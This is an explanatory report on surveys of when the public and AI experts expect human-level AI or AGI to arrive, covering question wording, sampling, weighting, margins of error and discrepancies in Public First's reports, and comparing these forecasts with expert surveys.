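# When the public expects human-level AI, and whether those expectations shape policy and investment

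## What these polls ask, and how they are taken

*What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024), a report for the polling company Public First, found that 55% of Americans expected artificial intelligence to reach a human level by the end of the 2030s. Interpreting that figure requires knowing what respondents understood by "a human level", which answers they could choose from, and how the pollsters found them. Researchers have asked Americans similar questions since at least 2017, and people who argue about AI policy quote the answers, sometimes for purposes the questions do not suit.

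### What counts as human-level AI

Human-level AI is AI that matches human ability, though this definition is imprecise because it doesn't specify which abilities or which humans. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do, and many writers use the term as a synonym for human-level AI. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

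Public First asked people when an AI "as smart as a human", whether a computer program or a robot, would first be developed, and let them decide what the quoted phrase meant. When the pollsters asked what an AI would have to do to be as smart as a human, over 40% said it would have to be able to feel emotions.

*High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter on the results of a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, uses far more specific wording. Machines reach that level when they can perform "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today better than the median human". The median human is the person in the middle of the range of ability at each task. The researchers told respondents to ignore work that law or culture reserves for people, such as jury service. They made no exception for physical work, so the definition, read literally, includes bricklaying and cleaning hotel rooms as well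 as accountancy.

A year earlier, the same researchers had run a pilot that defined human-level AI much more loosely, as computer systems that "operate with the intelligence of an average human being" and complete tasks or make decisions as successfully as the average person can. Respondents had to guess which tasks, and how many. A person could say without contradiction that AI had already met the pilot's standard but was decades away from meeting the 2018 one.

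Superintelligence is also hard to define in a questionnaire. Public First described it as an AI significantly more intelligent than any human, and in a separate question asked when AI would reach at least ten times the human level. Intelligence has no unit that would give "ten times" a precise meaning, so respondents probably took it to mean little more than "much smarter".

### Three ways to ask when

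An arrival question asks when, or whether, AI will reach some level. Pollsters word such questions in three main ways.

- A period question offers spans of years: "When will an AI as smart as a human first be developed: it already has been, in the 2020s, in the 2030s, later, never?"
- A fixed-date question names the year and asks for a probability: "How likely is it that such an AI will exist by 2038?"
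- A fixed-probability question names the probability and asks for the year: "By what year is there a 50% chance that such an AI will exist?"

Public First asked people to choose the period in which they expected human-level AI. The 2018 researchers asked about fixed dates 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. Surveys of AI experts often report their results for a fixed probability, as the year by which the median expert sees an even chance of human-level AI.

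The percentages from these polls measure different things. Public First's 55% is a share of people, while the 54% in the 2018 survey is the median respondent's estimate of the chance that high-level machine intelligence would exist by 2028, so the similarity between the two figures is a coincidence.

Period questions and fixed-date questions can give very different results even when people's beliefs are the same. Suppose every adult in a country believes there is a 20% chance that human-level AI arrives in the 2020s, 40% in the 2030s, 20% in the 2040s, and 20% later or never. If a period question asks when it is most likely to arrive, everyone picks the 2030s, and the headline is that 100% of the public expects human-level AI by the end of the 2030s. The same people would answer 60% to a fixed-date question about the chance of it arriving by then.

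Researchers can convert answers from one form into another. For the 2018 survey, they used a method from Katja Grace and colleagues, who had surveyed AI researchers in 2016. They fitted a smooth rising curve (the cumulative form of a gamma distribution, chosen by least squares) to each respondent's three probabilities. They then averaged the curves and found the year in which the average crossed 50%. But a curve of this type always climbs towards 100%, so it cannot represent the view that human-level AI will never come, which respondents can choose in a period question.

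### Who answers, and how far to trust the percentage

Pollsters draw a probability sample at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, usually a list of postal addresses in the United States. Ipsos, a large polling company, recruits its KnowledgePanel this way. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports on the October 2026 survey for ABC News and the Washington Post, which used that panel. Panel members answer online, but they did not sign up on their own initiative.

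Opt-in panels are pools of people who have signed up to take surveys, usually for small payments. The pollster selects from among them to get a plausible mix. The 2017 pilot is an extreme case because the researchers recruited on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online jobs.

Either kind of sample will be lopsided, and pollsters correct it by weighting, which means counting some respondents more than others. If people under 35 make up 30% of adults but only 20% of the sample, each of them counts as 1.5 people and everyone else as 0.875. Weighting corrects only for traits that the pollster has measured and for which a census provides the true figures. People who often fill in web surveys may well know more about chatbots than others of the same age, sex and region, and leaving that difference uncorrected is a problem in a poll about AI. The problem is greater outside rich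 countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field from the university's institute for human-centred AI, cautions that the Nigerian respondents in one 47-country online study were disproportionately urban and highly educated. Some figures from weighted surveys are also unweighted. The 2018 researchers left the weights out of their averaged forecast curve because they could not combine them with the resampling method they used to calculate error bands.

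The margin of error that accompanies most polls comes from a short formula. For a share *p* in a simple random sample of *n* people, at the usual 95% level, it is

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

and it is widest when *p* is one half. If the pollsters repeated the poll many times with fresh random draws, about 95 in 100 of their results would fall within that distance of the true figure. Elon University's survey of 1,005 American adults in July 2025, one of those that Stanford HAI used, gets a margin of 3.1 points from the formula. The 5,410 adults whom the Pew Research Center surveyed in August 2024 bring it down to 1.3. Small subgroups fare badly: only 195 people in the 2018 survey had a degree in computer science or engineering, and a percentage among them would carry a margin of 7 points. Weighting widens all of these, since a sample in which some people count double holds less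 information than its size suggests. A moderate amount of it can turn 3.1 points into 3.8.

The margin of error measures only the chance variation that comes from random sampling. It does not account for people who refused to take part, or for a definition that half the sample misread. Opt-in panels are not drawn at random, so their published margins assume that the weighted volunteers behave as a random sample would. Offering a "not sure" option also affects the results. When the Civic Health and Institutions Project asked Americans in all 50 states whether federal regulation of AI would go too far or not far enough, more than a third chose "not sure". Without that option, most of them would have picked a side, and the margin of error would have looked just as small.

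### Expecting it, wanting it, voting on it

The 55% figure concerns when people expect something to come, and the same poll shows that such expectations reveal little about whether people want it. Only 23% of Public First's respondents thought that trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea. In the 2018 survey, the median respondent thought high-level machine intelligence more likely than not within ten years, but 31% of respondents supported developing it, 27% opposed it, 29% neither supported nor opposed it, and 12% did not know.

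Some questions about attitudes to AI can be mistaken for forecasts. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports an October 2026 finding by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research that 64% of Americans hold this view. This is a judgement about pace, not a prediction of when human-level AI will arrive. Someone who believes human-level AI is fifty years off, or impossible, can still think chatbots have spread through schools too quickly.

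Salience, or how much an issue matters to people when they vote or act, is harder to measure. Pollsters ask which problems matter most to respondents, or what would change their vote. In the ABC, Post and Ipsos poll, 57% called AI bad for society, including 17% who called it extremely bad. Only 2% called it extremely good, so nearly all the strong feeling was negative. But a voter can think AI is extremely bad and still choose a candidate on the price of groceries, so these answers don't measure salience. The subject was also remote for many people in 2024, when 44% of Public First's respondents said they had not known that leading AI laboratories were trying to build a superintelligence.

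People who quote polls easily confuse the three. In his foreword to the Public First report, Daniel Castro, director of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wrote that the policies and priorities of elected officials "tend to reflect public sentiment". That may be true where voters are paying attention, but the fact that respondents approve of policies a pollster reads out to them is poor evidence that they are paying attention.

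### Whether it already exists

Of the people Public First polled in 2024, 28% said that an AI as smart as a human had already been developed. Some specialists had reached much the same view by then, so this answer need not reflect confusion. In a 2023 essay, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued that AGI had arrived, since language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 article, Musser recounts that argument and notes that the field reached AGI years ago by some older definitions, while by others current systems still lack essential faculties. He also quotes Agüera y Arcas's complaint that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence or are asking whether the machine is conscious.

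Musser's article was prompted by OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, Greg Brockman, the company's president, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account that Siegler (2026) relayed with some mockery in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, was less careful and posted that "AGI has arrived", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don’t Tell the Whole Story*.

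Much of the argument depended on one test, ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games that come without instructions. Players have to explore, work out the aim and then plan. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize, which makes the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% in another. The setups differed in their harness, the software around a model that controls what it can remember and use. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations.

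Many reports set the 99.9% beside the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. As The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out, Sol earned its score on the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, still an enormous jump. The higher figure is legitimate, since any developer can use the same memory features. However, ARC Prize holds that a future AGI should also be able to solve the games on the Standard harness, and it wrote of Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Its better reason for not making that claim, which I think is independent of the harness question, is the games' limited scope, since they are closed and deterministic and the real world is not.

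Scores have risen since. On 17 November 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. These figures are not comparable with Astra's 62.7%, because results on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* may come from either harness. The newest models still make mistakes on messier work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) cites OpenAI's own result that the new Astra answered 62.5% of questions correctly on all five attempts in a test of analysis from real spreadsheets and reports.

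In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in One Useful Thing in November 2026, Wharton professor Ethan Mollick tested Fable 5.2 against a deliberately modest standard for AGI. He defined AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, which leaves out physical work and most whole jobs. He concluded that the model "almost" met this standard. It produced a research paper that he judged better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students, but the paper ran to 182 pages because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and cut nothing.

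A respondent who says at the end of 2026 that human-level AI already exists may therefore be right under one questionnaire's definition and wrong under another's. "Yes" is easy to defend under the 2017 pilot's wording, which refers to programs that do as well as the average person at unspecified tasks, but hard to defend under the 2018 wording. Almost all economically relevant work includes nursing, cooking and construction, while the robotics system reported that November in PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* sorted parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines, with a 96% success rate. None of these scores is relevant for people who think a machine must feel emotions before it is as smart as a person.

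## The Public First polls: a majority expecting it by the end of the 2030s

The 55% figure from Public First, a British company, comes from a poll of Americans published in May 2024. That poll and the company's March 2023 poll of Americans both asked when an AI was "likely to be first developed that is as smart as a human". In 2023, 56% of respondents gave an answer before 2040, and Dupont and colleagues found 55% a year later. In each poll, about half of the people who gave such an answer thought that this kind of AI already existed.

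### Who answered

For the 2023 poll, 2,052 American adults filled in an online questionnaire between 8 and 19 March. Murphy (2023) gives the number as 2,053 in *New Polling on Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the company's announcement of the results.

A larger discrepancy concerns the weighting. In their 2023 American report, Dupont and colleagues say they weighted the results by age and gender, region and social grade. Social grade, a British system that sorts households by occupation, would be an odd choice for the United States. The data tables from Public First (2023) instead list age and gender, race, education and state. The tables are easier to believe because they show the effect of weighting by race. The 134 Hispanic respondents count as 378 people, nearly three each, while the 1,494 white respondents count as 1,230.

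Such uneven weights reduce a poll's precision. A standard estimate of the loss divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of the squared weights, which gives the number of equally weighted people who would be as informative. By this estimate, the adjustment for race alone makes the sample of 2,052 people equivalent to one of about 1,640 and widens the margin of error from 2.2 points to 2.4. The other adjustments must widen it further.

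The sample for the 2024 poll is less certain. Murphy (2024), in *New Polling on attitudes towards AI in the UK and US*, describes a survey of 1,007 American adults between 1 and 3 May, weighted by age and gender, census region, ethnicity and education. But Dupont and colleagues mention four polls across the two countries that year, and Murphy lists only one in each, so the question about when human-level AI will arrive may have gone to a different sample. If it did go to these 1,007 people, the difference between the 2023 and 2024 results has a margin of error of nearly 4 points. The fall from 56% to 55% is then no evidence of change, and a real shift of two or three points in either direction could easily have gone undetected.

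### What the majority contains

Respondents chose one answer from a list: it has already happened, the rest of the 2020s, each decade up to the 2060s, three longer periods reaching beyond 2200, never, or don't know. The pollsters added up the early answers to get the total for "by the end of the 2030s", a phrase respondents never saw. The 2023 tables break down this total by answer and by group.

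| Answer in March 2023 (%) | All | Men | Women | Aged 18–24 | Aged 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already happened | 28 | 24 | 32 | 27 | 26 |
| 2023–2029 | 14 | 17 | 12 | 18 | 10 |
| 2030–2039 | 14 | 17 | 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 2040 or later | 17 | 21 | 16 | 30 | 13 |
| Never | 9 | 8 | 9 | 5 | 16 |
| Don't know | 17 | 13 | 21 | 5 | 25 |

*Because of rounding, columns may not add up to exactly 100.*

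The 56% is the sum of the first three rows, 28 + 14 + 14. In 2024, 28% again said human-level AI had already happened, and another 27% expected it between then and 2039. Of the 72% who did not say it already existed, fewer than four in ten expected it by 2039.

Including people who think human-level AI already exists is legitimate if the question is how many think it will exist by 2040, since they presumably expect it to exist then too. But the 55% is misleading when quoted as the share of Americans who expect human-level AI to arrive in the future. Someone who expects it in 2035 might want the government to prepare for it, while someone who believes ChatGPT is already as smart as a human, and whose life has gone on much as before, has no obvious reason to.

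The total also hides differences between groups. Men and women had similar totals, at 58% and 54%, but women were more likely to say that human-level AI was already here, and men were more likely to name a date between 2023 and 2039 (34% against 22%). People without a degree said "already" more often than graduates did (30% against 23%). The share was 40% among Black respondents, but there were only 266 of them, so the margin of error is about 6 points. Totals barely differed by party, at 57% for both Republicans and Democrats and 55% for independents.

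Older people differed mainly in being less willing to give a date. Only 46% of those aged 65 and over put the arrival of human-level AI before 2040, but a quarter said they did not know, and they were about as likely as the youngest group to say it had already arrived.

### Two versions of the 2023 result

The summary and body of the 2023 American report give different results for the same question. In the summary, Dupont and colleagues write that respondents on average expected human-level AI between 2023 and 2029, and that 28% thought it had already happened. They say this average was earlier than implied by the leading prediction markets, where people bet on future events. In the body, the median answer is 2030–2039, 21% say it has already happened, and the public's view matches the markets.

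The treatment of "don't know" can account for the two medians. Of every 100 respondents, 28 say "already", 14 say the 2020s, 14 say the 2030s, and 17 don't know. If the 17 are counted after everyone who gave an earlier or later date, the median falls in the 2030s. If they are excluded, 83 people remain, and the median is the 42nd, the last of those who chose the 2020s, so rounding in the published percentages could reverse the result. Either way, it is strange to say that people "on average" expected human-level AI in 2023–2029, since only 14% chose that period and the median falls there because so many others said it was already here.

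Dupont and colleagues did leave out "don't know" answers elsewhere in the report. In the summary, they say 19% saw at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction within a century, but in the body they give the figure as 26% of those who expressed an opinion.

The same explanation doesn't account for the gap between 28% and 21%, because excluding people who gave no opinion raises the 28% to about 34%. The 21% isn't a subgroup's result either, since the lowest figure in any column of the table is 22%, for the Northeast.

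A copying error is more likely. The passage with the 21% also appears, word for word, in Dupont and colleagues' report on a British poll taken the same month, where the summary and the body agree on a median of 2030–2039. Other British material seems to have ended up in the American report. The American summary gives 63% as wanting to ban children from using AI tools in exams and 41% for homework. Those are the British results, and the body gives 55% and 36% for Americans. The American data tables also include a question about spending on "public services like the NHS".

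Only Public First could confirm where the 21% came from. But the tables support the 28%, and so does the 56% that the company quoted from the same data in 2024, because that figure cannot be reached with 21%.

### What people meant by "as smart as a human"

Right after the arrival question, the 2023 pollsters asked what an AI would have to do to be as smart as a human, and let people choose as many answers as they liked. The most common answer was holding a conversation with a human (47%), followed by feeling emotions (45%), being creative (43%) and discovering a new scientific idea (40%). Fewer people chose making new art (28%) or writing a poem (23%), and 12% said that an AI could never be as smart as a human.

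By March 2023 ChatGPT could hold a conversation and write a poem, so "already" was a reasonable answer, and perhaps the only consistent one, for someone whose only requirement was conversation. That answer is much harder to reconcile with a requirement for emotions. Only 8% of the sample thought the most advanced AIs could feel pain, and although pain is not an emotion, it seems unlikely that many more would have said they could feel joy or fear. The tables break answers down by age, race and party but not by answers to other questions, so they don't show how many respondents answered "already" while also requiring emotions.

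Another question offers a rough check on the "already" answers. The pollsters asked which animal's intelligence most closely matched that of the best AI of the day, and 29% chose a human adult, 13% a monkey and 10% a dog, while 30% did not know. The 29% is close to the 28% who said "already", which suggests that more than a quarter of Americans did think of AI as humanlike in intelligence and were not just clicking on the first option.

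Other answers suggest that this opinion did not rest on much knowledge. Only 54% ticked chess as something AI could do at a human level, although a computer had beaten the world champion in the 1990s. Just 29% thought AI would be able to make a scientific discovery within ten years, which is low given that 40% regarded discovery as part of being as smart as a human and 56% expected AI that smart before 2040. The format explains some of this. Dupont and colleagues note in the British report that people asked to select everything they agree with tend to miss some items, so the percentages come out too low. Even so, many respondents seem to have answered from a general impression of how clever AI was.

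### A year of chatbots and no change in the date

The forecasts were surprisingly stable between 2023 and 2024, given how much else changed. The share of Americans who had used ChatGPT more than once rose from 20% to 35%, and the share who thought AI was developing faster than they had expected rose from 42% to 51%. People who are surprised by the speed of progress should move their forecasts earlier, but the share expecting human-level AI by the end of the 2030s did not rise, and neither did the share who thought it had already arrived.

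Part of the explanation may be that the answer periods are too wide. A person who moved their forecast from 2038 to 2031 would have ticked the same box both times. The polls also sampled different people each year, so changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out. Some people who tried ChatGPT may have been impressed, while others may have found it less clever than they expected. But the width of the periods doesn't affect the share saying "already", which did not change after a year of much heavier use. This is more consistent with a fairly settled attitude to AI than with forecasts that people revise when they get new information.

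The 55% figure dates from the spring of 2024, so it may not reflect current opinion. Opinion held steady for one year, but that does not show that it held steady through the next two.

### Ten times as smart

When asked in 2024 about AI ten times as intelligent as a human, fewer people said it already existed than had said so of human-level AI, and somewhat more said it would never come. About half expected it by the end of the 2040s. Taken at face value, this total and the one for human-level AI put the two only about a decade apart.

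Most respondents did not welcome the prospect. Dupont and colleagues report that 23% thought it was a good idea to try to create a superintelligence. If someone succeeded in the next thirty years, 47% thought it likely that the AI would seek power for itself, and 40% that it would seek to destroy human civilisation. Only around 30% thought a radical acceleration of economic growth likely, and 18% an end to war. When asked about the pace of development, about a third wanted to keep the current pace, another third wanted to slow down, and a small minority wanted to speed up.

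These answers are probably less firm than they seem, since many respondents had not known that AI companies were trying to build such AI. They also depend on the alternative the question offers. Asked to choose between staying at the technological frontier and developing AI responsibly even if countries like China took the lead, 43% of Americans chose the frontier and 35% chose responsible development.

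### The British polls

Public First also asked people in Britain when they expected human-level AI, and a smaller share there expected it by the end of the 2030s. Dupont and colleagues' 2024 British report put the figure at 47%, compared with 49% the year before. The 2023 poll surveyed 2,003 adults between 8 and 14 March. Murphy describes a 2024 survey of 1,010 adults between 2 and 8 May, but again it is unclear whether this was the sample that answered the question.

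At first sight, Americans expect human-level AI sooner than the British do. Subtracting the people who thought it already existed gives a different picture.

| Poll | By the end of the 2030s, in total (%) | Already happened (%) | Between the poll and 2039 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2023 | 56 | 28 | 28 |
| UK, 2023 | 49 | 21 | 28 |
| US, 2024 | 55 | 28 | 27 |
| UK, 2024 | 47 | 20 | 27 |

The last column is the same in both countries in both years, within a point of rounding. The gap between the countries, 7 points in 2023 and 8 in 2024, comes entirely from Americans being more likely to say that human-level AI is already here.

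The reason is unclear. A stricter British idea of intelligence might explain some of it, since 49% of British respondents in 2023 said an AI would have to feel emotions, 4 points more than in the United States. For the other requirements, conversation (46%) and creativity (44%), the British figures were within a point of the American ones. British respondents also rated the AI of the day almost as highly as Americans did, with 27% saying its intelligence was closest to a human adult's, 2 points below the American figure.

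The 2024 British report also gives inconsistent figures for AI ten times as intelligent as a human. The summary says that 39% expected it by the end of the 2040s, but the body says "around half the public". The body may exclude "don't know" answers, because 39% of everyone is half of those with an opinion if 22% had none. But its sentence is also nearly identical to one in the American report of a month earlier, where "around half" was the American result. This time the British report may have reused text from the American one, rather than the reverse.

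British respondents were slightly more negative about superintelligence than Americans. In 2024, 21% said trying to create one was a good idea, 51% said it was a bad idea and 60% said it was dangerous. Given the potential benefits and risks of advanced AI, 40% wanted to slow its development and 10% wanted to accelerate it. British respondents also chose responsible development over the technological frontier, by 43% to 39%, whereas Americans chose the frontier.

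## Public forecasts beside expert forecasts, 2018 and 2026

Public First polled only the general public, so its figures can't show whether Americans expect human-level AI earlier than specialists do. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans in 2018 and published the results in January 2019. They compared those results with AI researchers' forecasts and found that the public expected human-level AI decades earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, covers a panel in which experts and members of the public answer the same questions. In that panel, however, the public expected slower progress than the experts on a task that researchers can measure.

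### Three probabilities from each person

In *High-level machine intelligence*, the median respondent put the probability at 54% for 2028, 70% for 2038 and 88% for 2068. For 2028, a quarter of respondents gave 30% or less, and another quarter gave 70% or more.

Respondents read a demanding definition, but its only example was the subtle common-sense questions a travel agent would ask. This may have led them to think of conversation and office work rather than plumbing, and so to underestimate how hard the goal was.

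Respondents with a degree in computer science or engineering gave similar answers for the near future, with medians of 50% for 2028 and 70% for 2038. They seemed more doubtful that such machines would come within fifty years, with a median of 73% for 2068, compared with 88% for everyone else.

### From three answers to one date

An invented respondent shows how the curve-fitting works. Suppose this person answers 30% for 2028, 50% for 2038 and 80% for 2068. Counting from 2018, that gives three points, at 10, 20 and 50 years. The gamma curve gives the probability that the event has happened within *t* years:

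F(*t*) = (1/Γ(*k*)) × ∫₀^(*t*/*θ*) *u*^(*k*−1) *e*^(−*u*) d*u*

Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 1. The shape *k* controls how the curve rises at the start, and the scale *θ* stretches it along the time axis. The fitting procedure picks the values of *k* and *θ* that make this sum as small as possible:

(F(10) − 0.30)² + (F(20) − 0.50)² + (F(50) − 0.80)²

For the invented respondent, the best-fitting curve has a shape of about 0.9 and a scale of about 34 years, and it passes within half a percentage point of all three answers. It also gives probabilities for the years in between, such as 25% for 2026. The average of all the respondents' curves reached 50% in 2026, a year Zhang and Dafoe had not asked about.

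Adamczewski (2024) examined some known faults of this method in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, using surveys of AI researchers. A curve with two adjustable numbers can match any two answers exactly, but often not three. When it cannot, minimising squared errors tends to produce a curve that fits two answers closely and ignores the third. One researcher had given a 90% chance of an event within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When Adamczewski refitted the data with curves that pass through every answer, the combined forecast barely changed.

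Using the median of the researchers' curves instead of the mean made more difference, because a few researchers gave much higher probabilities than the rest. But in the American survey, the mean and the median for 2028 are both 54%, so using the median would probably not have moved the 2026 date much.

### What AI researchers expected at the time

Zhang and Dafoe compared their result with two surveys of specialists. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports one of them, conducted with four groups in 2012 and 2013. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of machines that could do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and the median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Only 170 of the 549 people contacted replied, and 72 of the 170 came from conferences on artificial general intelligence, whose participants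 were committed to building it. The median date for a 50% chance was 2040 in that group and between 2048 and 2050 in the other three. The medians exclude people who ticked "never", including 28 who thought the probability would never reach 90%, so 2075 is too early as a summary of all respondents.

Specialists at some earlier gatherings had been far more doubtful. At a 2006 conference on AI, 123 participants voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. According to results Müller and Bostrom obtained from the organisers, 41% said in more than fifty years, and another 41% said never.

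In the 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, researchers gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061, 35 years later than the American public's date of 2026. Experts also gave a later date in a study by Toby Walsh. According to *High-level machine intelligence*, the median expert in his study gave 2061 for an even chance, while the median non-expert gave 2039. His non-experts were readers of a news article about AI, so they were probably more interested in the subject than most people.

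The researchers had considered a harder goal than the public had, machines that beat human workers at every task. Zhang and Dafoe doubted that this explained the difference in forecasts, because they thought the gap was too large and said their 2017 pilot had produced similar results using the researchers' definition. But the loose wording they quote from the pilot sets a much lower bar than the researchers' definition does.

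The pilot also supports their conclusion. Its median probabilities were 44% by 2027, 62% by 2037 and 83% by 2067, all lower than in 2018 even though the goal was easier. The participants came from Mechanical Turk and may have been more sceptical to begin with, but if people had taken the definitions seriously, the easier goal should have produced higher probabilities.

The form of the question doesn't explain the gap either. Some participants in the 2023 round of the researcher survey answered questions about fixed dates, and Adamczewski reports their answers.

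| Median probability given | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 40 or 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| American public, 2017 pilot | 44% | 62% | 83% (50 years) |
| American public, 2018 | 54% | 70% | 88% (50 years) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 10% | 30% | 50% (40 years) |

The researchers answered five years later than the American public, when ChatGPT was already widely used, but still gave much lower probabilities. Their definition explains some of the difference, because it also required machines to be cheaper than human workers.

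Researchers also expected better outcomes from such machines than the public did. In the 2018 survey, 34% of Americans expected the effect on humanity to be harmful, including 12% who thought it could be extremely bad. On a scale from −2 to 2, the public's average was −0.17, while the researchers' was 0.08. Among the public, the correlation between the outcome people expected and their support for developing high-level machine intelligence was 0.69. This is strong for opinion research, but it doesn't take into account when people expect the machines to arrive.

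### Researchers' dates since 2016

AI Impacts, a research group, has repeated the 2016 survey three times. In 2022, researchers' date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2059, almost unchanged from 2061. It moved to 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the latest one. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, says that AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. The 2042 date therefore does not reflect anything AI systems did in 2025 or 2026.

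The AI Impacts survey does not represent everyone in the field. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published in six leading outlets in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts thinks the sample has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less. Researchers at these companies may expect faster progress than academics do, so a fuller sample might give an earlier date for human-level AI.

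The same survey also produced a date of 2098 for when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, whereas the 2042 date is for every *task*. Since an occupation is made up of tasks, the two dates ought to be close, and AI Impacts cannot fully explain why they are 56 years apart. In the 2023 round the gap was 69 years, between 2047 and 2116. Adamczewski argues for combining the two sets of answers, which for 2023 gave an even chance by 2073. He also found that six of the seven academic papers quoting either date gave only the one for tasks. Readers who know only that date will think researchers are closer to the public's view than their full answers suggest.

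*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether forecast dates have recently moved earlier because of real progress or because of an old habit of placing human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. The AI Impacts dates were 45 years ahead in 2016, 37 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 at the end of 2024. The habit can't explain the fall from 45 to 24, since it would have kept the distance constant, but the last two distances are both within its range. If researchers are following the evidence and progress stays fast, the distance should soon drop below 15 years. If they have settled back into the habit, the forecast date will start moving later by about a year every year.

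### Experts and the public on one panel

The Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in 2025 to ask the same people for forecasts repeatedly. Its first three surveys drew 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people who work in the AI industry. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting contests, and most finished in the top 2% of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

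In April and May 2026 the institute asked panellists about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

Experts gave a median date of 2050, and superforecasters gave 2047. A footnote in the institute's report defines AGI differently, using *top* human performance as the standard and setting no cost limit, but panellists more likely saw the definition in the main text, given how specific it is.

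Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. If it does, the experts' median answers imply a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050, so the overall chance by then is roughly 80% × 50%, or 40%. By the same calculation, the overall chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s.

Panellists were predicting when most of the panel would *agree* that AGI exists, which could happen well before or after AGI arrives. After critics pointed out that an earlier question also asked what panellists would say rather than what would happen, the Forecasting Research Institute changed how it described the result, including in *Introducing LEAP*, its post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

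The institute's report does not give the public's forecast for AGI, although members of the public took part in the same survey. It does give their forecast for a narrower goal. The institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that would take a human expert eight hours or more, a measure used by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

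The public was also more cautious on other questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the panel's first survey, the experts' median forecast was that people would use generative AI in 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's was 10%. Experts gave AI a 32% chance of becoming at least as important as the printing press or the Industrial Revolution, and the public gave it 22%.

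### Why the public is early on one question and late on the other

In 2018, the median American gave a 70% chance that machines would do almost all economically relevant work better than the median person by 2038. The median member of the public on the 2026 panel gave only a 50% chance that a machine would be able to finish a day's programming by 2037. The programming goal is much narrower and should be met first, probably by several years, because a machine that meets the broader goal must also be able to do this programming.

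The difference may come partly from the samples. The institute recruited its public panel mainly from especially engaged participants in its earlier projects. It paid them $8 a survey and offered prizes for accuracy, and the median participant spent 29 minutes answering. People who put in that much effort might forecast more cautiously than respondents to an ordinary poll. However, Murphy and colleagues compared participants who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had forecast badly, and neither group consistently expected faster progress. Carelessness is therefore a weak explanation for the slow forecasts, although the comparison covers only people willing to do long surveys.

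A belief that human-level AI already existed can't explain the 2018 result, although about half of the early majority in Public First's polls held that belief. Someone who held it in 2018 should have answered 100% for 2028, and at most a quarter of respondents gave any figure above 70%.

Even specialists seem to give earlier dates when the goal is loosely defined. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, reports an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news outlet Cybernews. The poll defined AGI as a system able to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. It found that 22% of the researchers thought AGI already existed and another 44% expected it within five years. These answers look closer to the American public's than to the forecasts of 2042 or 2050 in the larger expert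 surveys. The sample is tiny, and even if Cybernews had drawn it at random, the 22% would have a margin of error of about 8 points. The researchers had also seen two more years of progress than respondents to the AI Impacts survey.

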